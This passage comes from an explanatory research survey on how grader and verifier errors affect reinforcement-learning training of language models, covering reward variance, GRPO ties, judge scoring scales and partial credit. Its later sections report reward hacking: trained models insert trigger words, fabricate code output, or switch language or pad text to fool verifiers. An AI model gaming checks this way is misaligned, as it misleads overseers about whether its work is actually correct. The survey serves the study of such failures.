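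| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The last column averages the variance with accuracy on both sets of answers. Variance predicts the gain in proxy reward well, partly because a grader that spreads the answers to a prompt more widely also scores the same improvement as a larger gain. The gain in true reward is a fairer test. Its correlation with variance is 0.83 in the main experiment but only 0.26 to 0.41 in the repeats. Each correlation uses only a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately flattened. The combined measure does better than variance alone in all four experiments, though only slightly in the third, where the five trained reward models had similar variances.

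Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem, because it also multiplies the noise in a gradient estimated from a few answers. In preliminary tests, it didn't change the pattern of results. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between answers, but they don't settle how best to do it.

### Four reward models on six initial policies

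In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested whether the best grader changes with the model. They used each of four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train six small language models. The Instruct models in the table are Meta's instruction-tuned versions, and the researchers fine-tuned the other four. The figures are gains in true reward, averaged over three runs. They are comparable only within a row because the rescaling differs between language models.

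| Initial policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

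The order of the reward models changes with the policy being trained. RM-Tulu-V2-8B beat the RewardBench leader by 0.042 on Llama-3.2-1B and lost to it by 0.036 on Pythia-2.8B, and both gaps are well outside the variation between runs. RewardBench was still useful, since its leader had the highest average for four of the six policies, although its lead on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was within the noise. For the other two policies, choosing the leader would have given up 13% to 16% of the best available gain.

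The training algorithm also affected the results. These runs used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When Razin and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO on the three smallest policies, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B, where all four gains fell between 0.274 and 0.290. On Pythia-1B, the RewardBench leader had the lowest gain of the four, 0.067 compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B.

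High reward variance was also not enough when accuracy was low. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and its own score rose the most every time. But it also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, between 64% and 68%, and training with it never produced the best true reward. On Llama-3.2-3B, its own score rose by 0.870, about twice the rise with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, but the true reward rose less.

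Variance depended heavily on the policy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had a variance of 0.500 on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and 0.261 on Meta's instruction-tuned version, and the other three reward models showed similar drops. Variance and accuracy together don't always predict which reward model will train a policy better. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B trained the policy better than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did under both algorithms, even though the two had the same on-policy accuracy of 70.0% and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had higher variance and static accuracy.

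Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the gaps between them has no effect. A perfectly accurate grader always picks the best of the N answers, so no other grader can do better. The flattened true reward would therefore be ideal for best-of-N, even though a model trained on it learns slowly. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the variance idea to direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

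### Tied groups in GRPO

If a verifier accepts a share $p$ of a model's answers to a prompt, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. The variance is highest when the verifier accepts half of the answers and zero when it accepts all or none. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that when all answers in a group get the same score, GRPO's advantage formula divides zero by zero, so setting the advantages to zero is a convention.

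Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much a group teaches. If the verifier accepts $k$ of the $G$ answers, with $k$ neither 0 nor $G$, the update for that prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability for accepted and rejected answers. The update moves the model toward the accepted answers and away from the rejected ones, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the scores. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.50 if the verifier accepts four answers and 0.33 if it accepts one.

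If each answer has probability $p$ of being accepted, the chance that a group of $G$ answers is unanimous, with all accepted or all rejected, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, this is under 1% for a model that solves the problem half the time and 66% for one that solves it 95% of the time, even if the verifier is perfect. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups overall are unanimous, using the solve rates in Big-Math, a dataset of about 216,000 problems.

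Larger groups are less often unanimous. For a problem that a model solves 5% of the time, going from 8 answers to 64 cuts the share of unanimous groups from 66% to about 4%. Another method, DAPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them. *Where Groups Split* (2026) instead predicts which prompts will divide the model's answers. It notes that Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, still can't create an advantage where the scores are identical.

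With graded scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also amplify noise. If half of a group scores 0.80 and the other half 0.85, GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1, as it would for scores of 0 and 1. This helps the stronger model in the programming example, whose small gaps reflect real differences in quality. But if a gap of 0.05 is only noise in the grader, the model gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

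*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a case from recommendation systems, where the reward for naming an item is the share of people who also named it. A group of answers whose only success is an item that one person in 40 named can get the same advantage as a group whose success is an item that all 40 named. In one run, the KL divergence from the initial model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper treats this as a worst case because another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its answers.

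Some developers break ties with random noise. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates teaching slides and interactive web pages. Its judge often gives several slides the same score, so the developers add noise of up to 0.03 to the advantages so that tied groups still produce an update. *ReDit* (2025) adds noise to the rewards instead and reports faster learning and better results. Independent noise contains no information about which answer is better, so any benefit must come from something else, such as more varied exploration.

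CogEvol also reports that prompts can cause near-ties. When all the slide descriptions used as prompts came from a single generator, they were so uniform that the eight answers in each group got similar scores. Within 200 training steps the model was worse than before reinforcement learning. It recovered once the descriptions again came from several generators.

### Finer scores from AI judges

Developers can change how finely an AI judge scores answers just by changing its instructions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges that mark each rubric item true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained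 models on four test sets.

Ratings led to the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons: seven of the eight with the stronger judge and three of the eight with the weaker one. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain with the stronger judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, for Qwen3-1.7B on research questions. In a repeat with a 7-billion-parameter model, ratings led to the higher score in three of four comparisons.

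These gains didn't come from more accurate judgments. Zhang and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy against the consensus of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in all four of its settings, even though its ratings usually trained better models. The weaker judge was more accurate with ratings in three of four settings, but the models it trained were mostly no better. The accuracy comparison is rough because a rating one point off gets 90% credit, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

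Ratings separated answers better than true-or-false verdicts. With verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers to the same question had equal total scores, and ratings lowered this figure in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. At most 8.4% of groups were completely tied to begin with, which may be why the gains were modest.

The share of tied groups can depend strongly on the model being trained. When GPT-OSS-20B judged answers to the same medical questions under the same instructions, giving true-or-false verdicts without written explanations, 4.4% of groups were completely tied for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 38.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. Asking for an explanation before each verdict reduced the share for Qwen3-1.7B to 6.2% but barely changed the trained model's medical scores, which were 0.261 and 0.321 with explanations and 0.262 and 0.323 without. Tied groups waste computation,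 but a run may still have enough mixed groups to learn from.

Ties coincided with worse results when the weaker judge marked all the rubric items in one call to save money. For Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, the share of groups in which every answer got the same score rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the model's score on held-out questions from the same dataset fell from 0.516 to 0.494. Marking the items together also made this judge more lenient, so ties may not be the only cause of the drop.

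Developers can also get finer scores from the probabilities a judge assigns to its possible verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) combines such scores from several judges, giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges disagree strongly. The combination beat every single judge on a medical and a science benchmark, while a plain average of the judges' scores did not beat the best judge. The method changes several things at once, so these results don't isolate the value of finer scores.

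Finer scores also help developers notice changes in a model during training. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats a pass-or-fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff, so the verdict stays the same when the score moves without crossing the cutoff. Cole recommends at least three grades, such as fully, partly and not met. To test the idea, Cole took a judge with seven criteria and artificially stretched its scores on one criterion at a time, first for mathematics problems and then for science problems. All 14 changes were visible with three grades and none with pass-or-fail verdicts.

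Even the finest scale cannot distinguish a real improvement from a change that raises the scores on all criteria in the same pattern, such as a more flattering style that a judge mistakes for competence. Cole constructed two sets of answers with identical distributions of three-grade scores but implied accuracies that differed by 18 percentage points. Searches of the answers sampled in ordinary training found no exact case of this kind.

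## Which grading errors change what a model learns

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies grading errors by working out how the probability of each answer changes during training. The same wrong score can be harmful, harmless or even helpful, depending on how likely the model is to give each answer at the start. Neither accuracy nor reward variance distinguishes an error that derails training from one that makes no difference.

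### How an answer gains probability

In their simplified model, every complete answer $y$ has a single number $\ell(y)$, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\ell(y)}}{\sum_z e^{\ell(z)}}$$

When training maximizes the average score, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's current average score. The term in brackets is the answer's advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The advantage determines whether the logit rises or falls, and the answer's own probability scales the speed. A fairly good answer that the model gives all the time can therefore rise much faster than an excellent one that it rarely gives.

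A rising logit isn't enough to make an answer more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The logit has to rise faster than the average of all the logits, weighted by probability:

$$\frac{d \ln \pi(y)}{dt} = \frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} - \sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{d\ell(z)}{dt}$$

For simplicity, these equations assume a *linear softmax policy*, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer and training adjusts only the weights. They also assume that there is one prompt and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The equation for the logits further assumes that different answers share no features, so reinforcing one does not change the logits of the others.

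### Errors that make little difference

Shang and colleagues illustrate the theory with five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. In one version, the model initially gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so its average true reward is 0.

Suppose a grader gives one of the bad answers −0.5 instead of −1. The average score rises to 0.075, so the answer's advantage is −0.575 and its logit still falls, but more slowly. Training never lowers the average score in this model, so an answer that starts below the average stays below it. An error that leaves an answer's score below the average is therefore *benign*, unless the answer is the best one, because training then suppresses the answer the model should learn.

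Errors on answers that the model rarely gives are also benign, because the probability $\pi(y)$ multiplies their effect. Shang and colleagues prove this even for exact gradients, which take every answer into account, including those that a real training run would never sample. Let $p_0$ be the total initial probability of the answers that the grader misjudges, $\Delta$ its largest error and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. If

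$$p_0 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

then up to time $T$, the policy trained on the proxy reward and the policy trained on the true reward never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of answers. The guarantee weakens very quickly. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the misjudged answers may have a total probability of about one in 2 million if $T = 1$, and one in 50 billion if $T = 2$. At the learning rate of the five-answer experiment, $T = 1$ is only ten training steps.

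Stronger optimization can make rare answers common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes another example with five answers, in which the average true reward starts at 0.31 and the proxy overrates two rare, poor answers. Optimizing the proxy first raises the average true reward to about 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40.

### When a wrong score helps

If the grader gives the true rewards in the first example, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. The weighted average of all the logits rises at 0.135, faster than the best answer's logit, so the best answer becomes less likely even though it has the highest score. By the time the mediocre answer reaches 95%, training has stalled around it, with the best answer down to about 1% and its logit rising at only 0.003.

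Now suppose the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average score drops to −0.9, which gives the best answer an advantage of 1.9 and every other answer an advantage of −0.1. The best answer gains probability from the start, so this error is *beneficial*.

Shang and colleagues ran the example with three initial probabilities for the best answer, keeping the mediocre answer at 50% and dividing the remaining probability among the bad ones. The table shows how fast the best answer's probability initially grows or shrinks per unit of training time, as a fraction of its current value.

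| Initial probability of the best answer | Mediocre answer scored 0.8 | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.5% | +12.2% |
| 10% | −3.5% | +22.3% |
| 15% | +0.1% | +30.4% |

The less likely the best answer was at the start, the longer the correct score of 0.8 delayed training. Shang and colleagues found similar results when they estimated the gradient from sampled answers.

The usual measures would favor the true reward here, which is the wrong choice. Seven pairs of answers have a true order, and the faulty grader gets only four right because it ties the mediocre answer with the three bad ones. With the 5% start, the initial reward variance is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the faulty grader. A short trial run could also mislead, because training with the faulty grader slightly lowers the true reward at first, as the model moves some probability from the mediocre answer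 to the bad ones.

The accompanying theorem shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If $p$ is the initial probability of the best answer, training on the true reward takes a time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the beneficial error takes at most order $p^{-1}$. But the ratio between these bounds grows only tenfold when $p$ shrinks by a factor of $10^{13}$, so the theorem proves that the trap exists but is little help in estimating its size in practice.

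### Two kinds of harmful error

The well-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. A model that maximizes the score will then give the bad answer, which is called reward hacking.

A bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if that score is above the model's average and the model gives the bad answer more often than the best one. Suppose the answer scored 0.8 in the example really deserves −1. The best answer still has the top score, so the model doesn't end up reward hacking in the long run, but it stalls on a bad answer on the way to the best one. A test of ranking accuracy would miss this error. The other four answers are now equally bad, so the only pairs with a true order are those that include the best answer, and the grader ranks all of those correctly.

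### Similar answers and different algorithms

Real answers have features in common. A program that fails one unusual case may be nearly identical to a correct program, and training on either will affect both. If $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of answer $y$, the full equation is

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\left(r(z) - \bar r\right)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$ is positive for answers that training tends to move together and negative for those it moves in opposite directions. When the mediocre and best answers are similar, reinforcing the mediocre one can also raise the best one, and the trap may disappear. Shang and colleagues prove that if the two are similar enough, the previously beneficial error of giving the mediocre answer a low score keeps the model from ever getting close to the best possible reward. When the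 inner product is negative, the trap is worse, and from some initial policies a model trained on the true reward never escapes it.

This limits how developers can use the classification. To decide whether a low score for a mediocre answer will help, they need to know how the network relates that answer to better ones, and a list of scores doesn't show this.

The training algorithm also affects what a model learns. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem on which the initial model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Best-of-N sampling solves it with a few samples. Plain policy gradient first makes the best answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises. The algorithm then needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward.

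A KL penalty toward the initial model doesn't prevent this. A strong penalty keeps the model from moving far enough to reach the best average, and under a weak one the probability of the best answer can collapse. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly resetting the reference model to the current policy helps. Each stage can then have a strong penalty without limiting the final result, and the number of steps on the same problem grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ at most. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) proposes changing the update so that it depends on an answer's advantage multiplied by how surprising the answer is. Remedies like these may let a developer avoid the trap while keeping the correct scores.

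### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn the theory into a test for reward models. As in RewardBench, each item has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. *Harm-aware accuracy* forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the model's average on that prompt, because such an answer generally won't gain probability. The reward model passes an item if

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\left\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\right\}$$

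Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. The mistake counts for a model whose answers average 0.1, but not for one whose answers average 0.5. The tester therefore has to sample answers from the particular model to estimate $\bar r(x)$, and Shang and colleagues sampled ten per prompt. When the rule excludes an error, the preferred answer also scores below the average. The rule is too lenient if that answer is excellent, because training will suppress it.

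To test whether the measure predicts results, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and, like Razin and colleagues, used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. The first two columns of figures below are rank correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results. The last two show how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

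| Model trained | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The harm-aware measure picks out the best reward model for both Llama models. It doesn't help for OLMo or Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and for OLMo the correlation is negative with either measure. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the harm-aware measure changed the accuracy of only three reward models, by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is probably because the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, so its own answers scored so low that few rejected answers fell below their average.

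Ordinary and harm-aware accuracy can both fail to predict how well a reward model will train a particular model. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8% for all four models trained, and its harm-aware accuracy ranged from 83.2% to 89.2%. Yet it was the best of the 13 reward models for training OLMo and the worst for the other three models. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it lowered the true reward by 1.945, while each of the other 12 raised it by 0.348 to 0.457.

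Harm-aware accuracy had a similar advantage with a different set of prompts, with a different reward model as the true reward, and with a GPT model judging the results. Giving less weight to answers the trained model was unlikely to write, as the theory of rare answers suggests, didn't consistently help. Both measures predicted the results much less well when Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, instead of on the training prompts.

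Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings contain too little information about the true reward and that benchmarks leave out relevant prompts and answers. Their own test adjusts the passing mark to the model but still takes its answer pairs from UltraFeedback, so it can also miss errors on answers that only the trained model would write.

### When partial credit becomes a trap

The theory also applies to tasks with several requirements, where a verifier can give credit for each requirement an answer meets or only for meeting all of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a checklist, so an answer that meets two of three requirements gets 2/3. This gives the model something to learn from when no answer is fully correct, but it also rewards incomplete answers.

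Suppose a model meets both of two requirements 1% of the time, only the easier one 39% of the time, and neither 60% of the time, and treat each outcome as a single answer. If each requirement earns half a point, the average score is 0.205. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average. The logit for meeting both rises at 0.01 × 0.795, or about 0.008. The logit for meeting only the easier one rises at 0.39 × 0.295, or about 0.115, which is about 14 times as fast. If the model gets credit only for meeting both, the partly correct answer has a slightly negative advantage and its logit falls.

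Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with all-or-nothing credit by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In each dataset, every prompt had the same two instructions added. One dataset required the answer to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start, the model was far more likely to meet one of these requirements than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with all-or-nothing credit. Another dataset required the answer to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model was about equally likely to meet these two requirements at the start, and both scoring methods worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs of instructions.

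All-or-nothing credit is unreliable when full success is rare. On the dataset with the alphabet instruction, the model trained this way learned both requirements in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. These runs sampled 96 answers per prompt, and smaller groups would have included a success less often. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support factual claims, argues against all-or-nothing credit because it tends to give every answer in a group a zero when the model can't reliably get all parts of an answer right.

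Unequal starting probabilities don't always create a trap. In two other pairs of instructions that Shang and colleagues tested, one instruction was much easier at the start, yet the model learned both quickly with partial credit. With all-or-nothing credit, it learned both instructions in one pair but failed to do so in the other.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same trap when they rewarded models for giving up safely. They gave 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward $c$ for a fallback, such as answering "I don't know". If $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error, the average reward is $p_S + c\,(1 - p_S - p_E)$. The fallback has a positive advantage when $c$ is above this average, which simplifies to

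$$c > \frac{p_S}{p_S + p_E}$$

The right-hand side is the model's success rate when it tries, so the same fallback reward can discourage a weak model from trying without affecting a strong one.

In a maze task, a small network could earn a fallback reward by retreating to a safe square. With a reward of 0.1, it stopped retreating, and with 0.2, it made some progress before training leveled off. With every value tested from 0.3 up, it soon learned to retreat every time. Language models also collapsed, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up abstaining on every mathematics problem in its training set when the reward for abstaining was 0.4.

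A lower fallback reward would have defeated the purpose, since the designers really did prefer a fallback to an error. Arora and colleagues instead changed what training maximizes, to

$$(1-c)\,\log p_S + c\,\log(1 - p_E)$$

The gradient of $\log p_S$ is the gradient of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$, so training still pushes the model to succeed when success is rare. Trained with this objective, the same mathematics model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%.

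When partial credit is only meant to help a model reach fully correct answers, a developer can change the scoring as the model improves. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work on models that almost never produced a fully correct answer at first. In that work, starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing credit gave better results than all-or-nothing credit throughout.

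## When a model can exploit a verifier's mistakes

Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of a model's wrong answers. One accepts them at random, and the other accepts exactly those that contain a certain phrase. Their error rates are equal, but during training the model can get more reward from the phrase-matching verifier by using the phrase more often, whereas it can get more from the random one only by being right more often.

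*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier error *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

### Random errors

Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

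$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Grader 2 in the opening example, which misjudges 10% of all answers, has a J of 0.8.

If the model is correct with probability $c$, its average reward is $\mathrm{FPR} + Jc$. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives an advantage of $J(1-c)$ for correct answers and $-Jc$ for wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, these would be $1-c$ and $-c$, so on average random errors multiply the training signal by $J$.

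Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens under GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one correct answer and one wrong answer, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. When J is above zero, accuracy rises toward 100% on any problem the model can sometimes solve, and noise only slows the climb. At zero, training has no effect on average. Below zero, accuracy falls toward zero.

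To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
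| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Every change is in the direction the theory predicts. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the models trained with noisy verdicts would eventually have caught up with the one trained on clean ones.

The equation may explain why the two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different results. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier that makes only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.19. The one that makes only false positives accepts 74%, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.44. Because updates are divided by $\sigma$, they are about 2.3 times as large with the first verifier. In this experiment's groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because a verifier that accepts so few answers gives every answer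 the same reward in many groups. Late in training the order should reverse, because the equation predicts that the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives, but only $1/t$ with them.

A KL penalty changes the prediction because training then settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference model. A lower J then means lower final accuracy, no matter how long training lasts.

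Models also tolerated a lot of random noise in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. With half of the rewards flipped, where J is 0, the model didn't learn. In a different experiment, with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. J alone also can't explain why a Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4, or why some Qwen models have improved with completely random rewards.

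### Errors that follow a pattern

J stays the same throughout training if the verifier's errors are random, but it depends on what the model writes if they are systematic. On the benchmark in the opening example, grader 1 accepts 2 of every 50 wrong answers, so J is 0.96. But it accepts 40 of model B's 70 wrong answers, so J is 0.43 there, and J falls toward zero as training removes the wrong answers it still rejects.

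Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors using addition and subtraction of long decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, corrupting the checker in a different way for each run. Two of the corrupted checkers accepted any answer that contained a trigger word, which was conversational for one checker and associated with programming for the other. The table gives pass@1, the share of 500 new problems that the model solved on a single try.

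| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with the conversational word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
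| Accepts any answer with the programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false positives did far more harm than random errors. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy leveled off. With the conversational trigger, models added the word to otherwise ordinary worked solutions, many of them correct, whereas with the programming trigger they wrote code and made up its output, so almost all their answers were wrong. The effects of both word triggers and the near-miss rule were similar across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

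Egashira and colleagues then looked for properties that could predict these outcomes before training. One is how often the model's answers contain the trigger. The other is the trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a perfect verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage under the perfect verifier. A positive value means that the trigger tends to appear in correct answers. They trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. The initial frequencies ranged from 5% to 15%. Four of the runs show the pattern:

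| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases associated with wrong answers caused a collapse, while rarer ones mostly faded as the model learned to solve the problems. When phrases were associated with correct answers, even rare ones spread along with those answers and led to a plateau.

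Gupta and Joshi summarize these results as damage following the trigger's initial frequency times its conditional advantage. In the four runs above, damage does increase as this product gets further from zero, among triggers with the same sign. But the sign also matters, because a negative product can lead to a collapse where a positive one leads to a plateau. Egashira and colleagues report the two factors separately. They could do only one run per phrase, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

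A lower initial error rate didn't guarantee a better result. In one test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it trained worse models, probably because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. The trigger's reliability also mattered. When the programming word earned a false reward only half of the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect verifier.

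Systematic false negatives were much less harmful because models could learn to avoid them. A verifier that rejected every answer in English started with a J close to zero, yet both models learned the task. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Models can't avoid false negatives this way if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of problems.

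A verifier flaw that ruins one model can leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the programming word during training, so the verifier that had ruined the two base models trained it about as well as a perfect one. The near-miss verifier was worse for this model, which collapsed at most of the tolerances tested. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to push it toward fully correct ones.

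Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### How accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues give an exact condition for wrong answers to make up a growing share of the answers a verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_R$ be the gradients of each group's log-probability, which point in the direction that makes that group more likely. Then $q$ grows exactly when

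$$(s_E - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_E - s_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term, *leakage*, is a side effect of learning to be correct. It is positive when a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. If the change instead favors correct answers over accepted errors, the term is negative and works against the errors. The second term, *hack bias*, comes from the accepted errors' contribution to the reward signal. It is never negative and grows with $q$, so it promotes accepted errors more when they are already common.

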